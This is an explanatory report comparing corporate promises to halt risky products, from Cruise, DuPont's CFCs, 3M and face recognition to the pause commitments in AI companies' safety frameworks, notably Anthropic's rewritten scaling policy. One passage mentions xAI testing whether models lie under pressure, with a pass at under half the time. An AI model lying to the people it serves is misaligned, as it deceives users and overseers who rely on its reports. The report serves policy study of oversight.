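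In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the US Justice Department. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company kept to the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement. The admission and the law firm's evidence can both be right, because a company can send a regulator the video and still intend to keep the worst fact out of the written record. But someone who read only the company's own inquiry would have formed too favorable a view of Cruise.

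The penalties were small, totaling about $2.1 million, not counting a private settlement with the injured woman. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, after offering $75,000, and agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce the next month. By late January, 11 employees with some connection to the briefings had left.

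### Why GM stopped paying

In 2024, Cruise put cars back on the road in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people behind the wheel. GM executives had said repeatedly for more than a year that the robotaxis would return, Mathews (2024) wrote in Fortune. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis and move Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for its own cars.

GM (2024) gave two reasons for stopping robotaxi development: the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business, and growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, enough to cover all three of Cruise's penalties with one day's savings. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that starting and growing a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). More than $10 billion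 had already been spent since 2016, according to Rivard's *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (2024).

It helps to keep Cruise's three problems apart:

| Problem | What it stopped | What could solve it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty response to a collision | Driverless use of the old software | A software update | Cruise developed the update within about a month |
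| Regulators' loss of trust | Permits in California, then driverless service everywhere | New managers, full disclosure and time | Supervised driving resumed, but driverless service never did |
| Cost of building the business | GM's funding | Billions of dollars more | GM cancelled the program |

The crash probably contributed to GM's decision to cancel Cruise, although GM did not give safety as its reason and the known software fault was no longer an obstacle. Waymo kept expanding while Cruise was off the road, and was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week by late 2024. The longer Cruise stayed away, the more GM would have had to spend to catch up, and the less it could expect to earn. If Cruise had told the DMV everything on October 3, it might have had a short pause and a recall, and GM might have kept funding it. We can't know, because other companies left the business around the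 same time without a crash like Cruise's.

### Argo AI and Apple

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Argo had been running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin since that spring. The company had failed to attract new investors, and no safety failure prompted the closure. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Ford put its money into driver assistance instead, as GM did two years later.

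Apple worked on a car for about ten years and never showed one to the public. In February 2024 it told the nearly 2,000 people on the project that it was ending the project, and moved many of them to work on artificial intelligence. According to press reports, Apple had spent more than $10 billion and repeatedly changed its plans for how much of the driving the car should do. Apple didn't publish its reasons for stopping, so they are less certain than Argo's, but its test cars had no serious accident on record.

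Argo and Apple are a small comparison group, but they show that an expensive self-driving program could easily end in the early 2020s without an accident. This makes it much less certain that crashes ended the programs at Uber and Cruise, even though each company was out of the business within three years of a terrible crash. The crashes clearly caused the pauses. At most, we can say that they may have hastened cancellations that were likely anyway.

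### Parents that could afford to leave

Ford, Apple, Uber and GM all had another business to fall back on. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, so the program mattered to its strategy and share price. But GM's revenue was more than $170 billion in 2023, nearly all of it from making, selling and financing ordinary vehicles. It could close Cruise's robotaxi business and still be a large, profitable company.

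Cruise's own managers had no such alternative, which may partly explain why they pleaded with the DMV for more time. Their position was much like that of the heads of small drug firms who kept their only candidate going. Researchers recommend bringing in a new decision-maker to counter escalation of commitment, and a parent company can fill that role. GM quit after spending more than $10 billion, so a large sunk cost doesn't keep every company from quitting.

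However, a parent company that can afford to end a program won't necessarily do so because the program is dangerous. GM kept funding Cruise after the dragging and the suspension, including $850 million in June 2024, and stopped when the expected return no longer justified the cost. The same reasoning would have led GM to close a safe program that cost too much, and might have led it to keep a dangerous one that made money.

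Outsiders also know little about what GM did in the weeks after the crash. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but revealed nothing about GM's. The firm wrote that Cruise operated largely independently. That may be accurate, but without GM's discussions we can't tell whether GM pushed for the nationwide pause, merely approved it or learned of it afterwards.

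A wealthy parent company can also keep a program running. Alphabet, which owns Google, has supported Waymo through many years of losses that an independent company might not have survived. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company that could close them and continue with its other businesses, although Google's AI laboratory has one.

### Waymo's two freeway halts

More recently, Waymo paused a service to fix a problem, then had the same problem after restarting. On May 18, 2026, its driverless cars entered active construction zones on California freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and began bringing the rides back in late July, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

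On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because construction workers might be in their path. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The company did not say how long the suspension would last (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

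Nobody had been hurt in the November incidents. Waymo calculates that over 270 million miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. The figures are also averages over every kind of road, so a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be dangerous to someone repairing a freeway at night.

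The first halt was prompt, but it failed in the same way as the first grounding of the Comet, because the company put the cars back into service before fixing the fault. Waymo was luckier than de Havilland, since nobody died when the fault recurred. The new ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its fixes work. Meanwhile, Waymo can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. It can therefore wait much more easily than Cruise could, which had stopped its whole driverless service.

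## Has a company kept a public promise to stop if harm was shown?

The American chemical company DuPont promised in 1975 to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold as Freon, if they proved harmful, and in 1988 it announced that it would do so. This is probably the closest older parallel to an AI company's pause commitment. Companies that make such promises often don't name anyone to decide whether harm has been shown, whereas the California DMV will decide when Waymo's fixes are good enough for freeways.

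CFCs cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and put the bubbles in foam. They were cheap, barely toxic and nonflammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break down, releasing chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules because it survives each round of reactions. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. DuPont had more to lose than any other producer, with more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

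### The promise

DuPont at first dismissed the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. Raymond McCarthy, a vice-president, told Congress in 1974 that it was "purely speculative" (Multinational Monitor, 1990). The next year the company bought full-page newspaper advertisements. *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace case study, quotes the one in the *New York Times* of June 30, 1975. In it, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused "a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer".

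In another version of the promise, which Maxwell and Briscoe cite from an October 1975 *Physics Today* article, the condition was "credible research" showing a significant threat to health "or the environment". This version is broader, since damage to crops or plankton would count. By 1988 DuPont's chairman was describing the condition as a threat to health. None of the versions specified how much ozone loss would count, who would assess the evidence, or how soon production would end.

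### Thirteen years of evidence

DuPont then urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results of university research, which it and other CFC makers were funding with $3 million to $5 million. In a talk from the mid-1970s, reproduced by Perfumer & Flavorist (2016), a DuPont scientist said that waiting until 1978 would destroy an extra 0.5 percent of the ozone, too little to detect. This was a fair argument for one short delay, but the same calculation would have supported another in 1978 and another after that. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, the small losses add up.

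Some customers and regulators acted without waiting. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its aerosols, and other consumer brands followed. US agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in March 1978, according to *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1993. The National Academy of Sciences then predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent, and in 1980 the EPA proposed restricting the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist.

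The evidence weakened in 1982 and 1983, when the academy cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration also had little interest in new rules. DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*), but it stopped funding that work.

Maxwell and Briscoe connect the decision to end the research to the lower estimates as well as to politics. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, gave an earlier date in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He said the threat of regulation receded in 1979 and 1980, and all the producers dropped their programs within a year. If Parson is right, DuPont stopped looking for substitutes while the academy's estimate was still 16 percent. That would be hard to reconcile with a sincere intention to stop production if the evidence held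 up, because a company that expects it may have to stop should want a replacement ready.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, tested what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont announced its support for an international limit on emissions, but maintained that current levels posed "no immediate hazard". It also acknowledged that resolving the main scientific uncertainties "could take decades".

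In September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs by 1998. DuPont supported the treaty, partly because it preferred a weaker international rule to a stricter American one. Within weeks, scientists had strong evidence from flights into the Antarctic ozone hole that chlorine was destroying the ozone there.

### The refusal and the reversal

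Early in 1988, three US senators wrote to DuPont to remind it of its 1975 promise. Richard Heckert, the chairman, replied on March 4 that DuPont stood by the promise, but he declined to act on it because the science did not yet show "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He argued that nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any change in the ozone.

On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Existing models had predicted such losses much later. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. McFarland and Steed recommended ending nearly all CFC production, and senior managers agreed within a week.

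DuPont announced the change on March 24, less than three weeks after Heckert's refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) reported that DuPont had calculated that the rate of ozone destruction could more than double over the next century even if countries met the Montreal targets early. The company denied that the senators' letter had affected its decision. But when its officials visited several senators to explain the new policy, they skipped Robert Stafford, who had initiated the letter.

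DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, roughly 2 percent of its total sales, and did not yet have a replacement for their main uses. The best candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioners, a gas called HFC-134a, needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had recently stopped counting on another promising substitute, a solvent for electronics, after it poisoned laboratory animals.

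### How long stopping took

DuPont's March 1988 announcement gave no end date, and the company then revised its plans several times. Glas's *Du Pont's position on CFCs* gave the turn of the century as the goal. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported a new date after scientists found ozone was disappearing faster than expected. Supermarket News described the last two changes.

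| When DuPont announced it | Planned end of CFC production |
|---|---|
| March 1988 | No date |
| Later in 1988 | About 2000 |
| October 1991 | 1996 |
| March 1993 | End of 1994 |
| After the government asked for more time | End of 1995 |

The US government asked for the last delay because millions of cars still needed CFCs for their air conditioning. By then DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives and wanted customers to switch.

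The planned end of production came about seven and three-quarter years after the announcement and more than twenty years after the promise. Some of this delay was unavoidable, since stopping overnight would have left people unable to repair refrigerators. But DuPont also overestimated the difficulty. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such industry warnings. Less than two years later, DuPont chose 1996 as its own date for ending production.

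### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it followed the science. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. DuPont later pointed out to Congress that it had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally", more than two years before governments agreed to a complete phase-out. The timing supports this account. The company reversed itself days after the panel reported, while the head of the EPA did not call for going beyond the Montreal cuts until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

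However, Falkner notes that the panel's report neither proved the case against CFCs nor required any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the 50 percent cut as a reasonable precaution, as most industries that used CFCs did. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its managers also expected the findings to lead to stricter rules. One vice-president argued for announcing DuPont's exit before its rivals left the business, so that DuPont would get most of the public credit.

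Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's profit motive. Ordinary CFCs had become a poor business, with too many factories and no rise in real prices for more than a decade. The substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected to sell them for five to ten times as much. But nobody would pay that while the old chemicals were available, so DuPont needed governments to remove them from the market.

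A limit on every producer could also make the old chemicals more profitable. Suppose a firm makes units for 90 cents each and sells 100 of them at $1.00, earning $10. If all producers have to halve their output and the price rises to $1.50, the firm sells 50 units and earns $30. A firm that halved its output alone would lose those sales to its competitors. CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator, so buyers could bear a large price increase. The EPA estimated that producers might gain $7.2 billion from the treaty's cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*, and Congress later taxed CFC sales.

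This explains DuPont's support for a treaty better than it explains the announcement in March 1988. If DuPont had wanted only to profit from scarcity, it could have sold half as many CFCs at high prices for years under the Montreal rules. (It did go on selling them until the mid-1990s, so it gave up less of this profit than the announcement implied.)

Historians disagree about how ready the substitutes were. Parson says there had been no major breakthrough by March 1988, that DuPont "reacted in panic" to the panel's report, and that the crucial advances came afterwards, driven by the threat of regulation. *Lost in ozone again* (2011) replies that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980 and saw "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Both accounts can be true, since a company can hold a patent and still be years from a tested product. Parson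 also rejects a popular story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough, tracing it to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at DuPont's British rival ICI. Maxwell was an author of that article, so the emphasis on commercial motives in Maxwell's later paper calls for some caution, although it doesn't repeat the story.

Most plausibly, the panel's report determined when DuPont acted, and expected regulation and the prospect of selling substitutes made acting tolerable. Relying on substitutes was risky. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them. Still, the replacements eventually made more money than Freon had, according to CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

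### Who decides that harm has been shown?

DuPont eventually kept its promise, but the promise let DuPont decide whether harm had been shown. Heckert could therefore affirm the commitment and refuse to stop in the same letter.

DuPont's standard of evidence also rose over time. In 1974 it objected that no concrete evidence supported the theory. In 1979 it objected that nobody had detected any ozone loss. By March 1988 scientists had found both the ozone hole and the chlorine, and Heckert wanted to know how much of the change was due to CFCs. These were legitimate scientific questions, and DuPont's managers may have asked them in good faith. But people whose sales depend on a chemical are likely to give the next unanswered question more weight than a neutral judge would.

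A numerical threshold would have helped somewhat, but the promise would also have needed a rule for when to reverse a halt. If DuPont had promised to begin a phase-out once the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of more than 5 percent, the 16 percent estimate would have triggered the promise in about 1980. Two or three years later, the estimate was down to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont would have had a strong case for calling it a false alarm and restarting. The ozone hole then appeared in 1985. Even if DuPont had restarted, it would have had several more years of work on substitutes by the time it needed them.

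The condition had another weakness that a better judge could not have fixed. DuPont promised to respond to evidence that CFCs were causing harm, but CFCs go on destroying ozone long after they are produced. By the time anyone could measure the loss, decades of further damage were inevitable. A UN-backed assessment published in January 2023 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. To halt in time to prevent a slow, cumulative harm like this, a company has to promise to act on credible predictions.

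The Ozone Trends Panel became the judge of DuPont's promise almost by accident, since nobody had asked it to rule on that. If NASA had convened the panel two years later, the company might have waited two more years. DuPont had not chosen the panel and could not easily dismiss it, especially since the company's own scientist, McFarland, was a member. In these respects the panel resembled the committee that monitors a drug trial. McFarland's membership also raises the question of what Heckert knew when he wrote his letter of March 4, eleven days before the panel reported. McFarland may have had to keep the findings confidential, so the letter does not prove that Heckert was ignoring them.

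The promise was vague but probably better than nothing. Three senators tried to hold DuPont to it thirteen years later, and the company found the reminder embarrassing. The reminder alone seems unlikely to have changed the decision, since Heckert at first refused.

### 3M and PFOS

On May 16, 2000, the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, which it used in Scotchgard stain repellent, food packaging and firefighting foam. PFOS is one of the PFAS, a group now called "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. 3M had made no promise like DuPont's. It presented the decision as voluntary and responsible, and insisted that its products were safe.

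3M had known about part of the problem for about 25 years. In 1975 two university scientists told the company that they had found a fluorine compound in blood from the general public and suspected that it came from products like Scotchgard. 3M's own chemists later matched it to PFOS. The company also found high levels of fluorine compounds in its workers' blood, and in a 1978 study monkeys given large doses of PFOS died. When the 3M chemist Kris Hansen found PFOS in blood-bank samples in 1997, managers questioned her results and did not mention the earlier work, as Sharon Lerner reported for ProPublica in 2024.

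3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was in the blood of the general population, and gave the agency new animal studies over the next two years. Days after 3M announced its exit, the *New York Times* reported that the EPA had pressed the company to act and would have acted against the chemical if 3M had not. So the exit was voluntary only in that no one had yet ordered it.

The affected products brought in about 2 percent of 3M's nearly $16 billion in annual sales. 3M finished most of the phase-out by the end of 2002 and reformulated Scotchgard with a related chemical that leaves the body faster. It kept making other PFAS, and in December 2022 it announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025.

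When 3M stopped supplying PFOA, a close relative of PFOS that DuPont used to make Teflon, DuPont began producing its own, so 3M's exit did not end the use of these chemicals. DuPont's CFC substitutes also caused new problems. HFC-134a is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut back HFCs too. In both cases, the company's replacement fixed the problem that had forced it to stop, but the replacement had risks of its own that became clear later.

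### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three technology companies restricted their face-recognition products over four days. The software compares a photograph with a database of faces, and critics had warned that its errors could lead police to arrest the wrong person.

| Company | What it stopped | Until when |
|---|---|---|
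| IBM, June 8 | Offering general-purpose face recognition to anyone | No end date |
| Amazon, June 10 | Police use of its Rekognition software | One year |
| Microsoft, June 11 | Sales to US police departments | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's software misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. In July of that year the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 members to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had accepted matches at 80 percent confidence, when it advised the police to require 99 percent. The companies had two years to act on these findings before mass protests against the police made them do so.

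Amazon hoped that Congress would use the year to pass rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its halt until further notice. Microsoft tightened its terms further in 2024, when it barred US police from using its OpenAI-based service for face recognition. Microsoft's condition is easier to verify than DuPont's because anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law, although people could disagree about whether that law is grounded in human rights.

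IBM's halt was narrower than many people assumed. In 2023 it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that would include face matching for the police and immigration officials. IBM said that the system was not general-purpose software and did not conflict with its 2020 commitment. Because the commitment was limited to "general-purpose" software, IBM could decide for itself which systems it covered.

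Police forces could also turn to specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, which kept selling to them. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software misidentified him, the first publicly known case of its kind. None of the three companies supplied that software, so their halts would not have prevented the arrest.

The companies gave up very little. Microsoft said it had not been selling face recognition to US police departments. IBM's face-recognition business reportedly brought in no significant revenue. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that the best-known police customer for Rekognition, a sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying Amazon about $7 a month.

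DuPont took thirteen years to act on its promise to stop making CFCs if they were shown to be harmful, although they made up only about 2 percent of its sales and it expected to replace them with something more profitable. The products 3M gave up also made up about 2 percent of its sales. Hoechst, the German company that Falkner identifies as the first chemical firm to stop CFC production, earned only 0.5 percent of its revenue from CFCs. None of these products was a flagship program for the company as a whole, though Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, was one for the division that made it. Merck, by contrast, was earning more than a tenth of its revenue from Vioxx while it argued that patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen because naproxen protected the heart.

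## What have AI companies promised about pausing?

An AI company that promises to pause has much more at stake than DuPont had with CFCs, because the models that OpenAI and Anthropic would stop training are nearly their whole business.

Anthropic made the most explicit of these promises in 2023, when it committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready, except in extreme emergencies. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and now commits to delay only in situations that depend on its competitors. Other companies' policies also have exceptions.

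### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Safety frameworks are published company policies that link dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

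The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons needed Level 3 safeguards, such as filters to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic would test its models as it scaled them up. If a model was about to reach a capability before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were.

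A test result would trigger a pause, and Anthropic could end it by finishing the safeguards. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. It defined Levels 2 and 3 in detail but left Level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. Until it did, nobody could tell what safeguards Anthropic would have to build to end a pause at Level 4.

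The exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, made the exception much broader, and a catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would also have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

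Anthropic reported at the same time that it had broken its own rules in small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one field were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. The company considered the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what its Level 3 security standard required, then activated Level 3 safeguards later that month. The standard already excluded threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic amended a footnote to also exclude all other sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. The change was public, and Anthropic called it minor. But a company that writes its own standard can meet it either by improving its safeguards or by lowering the standard.

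### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

As written, the Seoul promise is very strong, because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for what competitors do. But each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and no outside body could rule that a company had crossed one. A company could raise its threshold and still keep the promise. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by early 2025, so what the promise means in practice depends on those documents.

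### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

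OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains as clear a promise to stop as any AI company has published. It requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with High capability, and during development as well if the capability is Critical. Until OpenAI has worked out what the safeguards for a Critical model should be, it is supposed to halt further development.

One of the triggers could come late, though. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it is a research agent better than any human scientist, or if AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is one generation every four weeks, so after three months the company would already have gone through about three generations.

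OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough, after hearing from the internal advisory group, and the board can reverse the decision. The usual way to end a pause is to improve the safeguards, but the framework also says OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm the facts rigorously, conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It also has to remain more protective than the other developer, though this doesn't guarantee much if that developer is reckless.

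In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would hold a model back once tests showed it was dangerous, but with a safety case, the people who want to proceed have to show that it's safe, as NASA's contractors normally did before a launch. How much this restrains OpenAI will depend on how readily its reviewers reject a case.

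### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put further development or release on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without them. The 2025 versions are looser because the response only "may involve" a hold. Google's own governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Google also warned that it might not adopt some of the framework's measures unless others in the industry did too.

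Meta said more bluntly in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it couldn't reduce. A leadership team decides whether to stop. But a model poses a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes that Meta lists. This could work much like a competitor clause, because once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the catastrophe.

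xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, barely mentions stopping development. In its framework of August 2025, it said it might temporarily shut down a running system that was making a catastrophe much more likely. Its conditions for release are easier to check than most, since they are scores on named tests, but they can be lenient. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, a model passes if it lies less than half the time.

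### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

The most important change since 2023 came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for the change. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

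Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory study, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. The US government had also done little about AI safety. And some of the safeguards that later levels might require could be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

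Williams and Freund also note that a company has a reason not to admit it has crossed a threshold if crossing it means expensive safeguards or a pause.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its Level 3 safeguards, but protection against theft by well-resourced states, previously a commitment for later levels, became a recommendation that it "cannot commit to following" alone. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

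| Version | What Anthropic does by default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | Pauses if the required safeguards are not ready | An extreme emergency |
| 2 (October 2024) | Pauses if the required safeguards are not ready | Another developer is reaching the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3 (February 2026) | Continues, while working on its own safety plans | Delays if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards |

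### What the company still commits to

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026), which describes two situations in which the company would have to wait. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so if a rival catches up before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic may continue without them.

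In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic then has to be at least as safe as those competitors, and delay until it is.

Neither applies when several companies are at about the same level and at least one of them has weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic can't assess. That seems the most likely situation, given Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also when companies are under the most pressure to hurry. Under a third part of the appendix, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

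Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes. It added a passage in April to make this clear, because readers had found the February version ambiguous. It also wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations that the appendix doesn't cover. That is useful as a statement of intent, but any company is free to stop its own work.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's account of the risks is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose the board. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

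Anthropic gave the trust more influence in late April, including the power to request an outside review of a risk report. But Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the company's share prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Neither the trust nor an outside reviewer has anything like the FAA's power to ground an aircraft.

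### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic after the rewrite. These critics had thought the pause commitment was binding, and complain that Anthropic let them believe it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, called the old pause commitments "implied", but others argue they were stronger.

The critics have the better case on the 2023 wording. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, with an exception only for an extreme emergency. Most people would call that an explicit promise. But by late 2024 the exception was broad enough that Anthropic could probably have used it as soon as a serious competitor failed to put adequate safeguards in place. Anyone who still thought in 2026 that Anthropic would stop regardless of its rivals had overlooked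 the exception, although Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting that impression.

Anthropic never claimed that the policy was permanent, and it published each change. It changed the policy before the policy required a pause, and was open about wanting to do so before its models reached the higher levels. This is more honest than ignoring the rule would have been, but it also means that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to give up much to keep it.

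Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was very likely.

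They still see a loss, because if Anthropic stopped its own work, people would have good reason to believe that it considered the danger serious, and governments might respond. A report that called the risk unacceptable while defending the decision to continue would get less attention. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They also argue that if competition prevents a pause, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for laws that bind everyone.

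### The threshold Anthropic has now met

The rewrite began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

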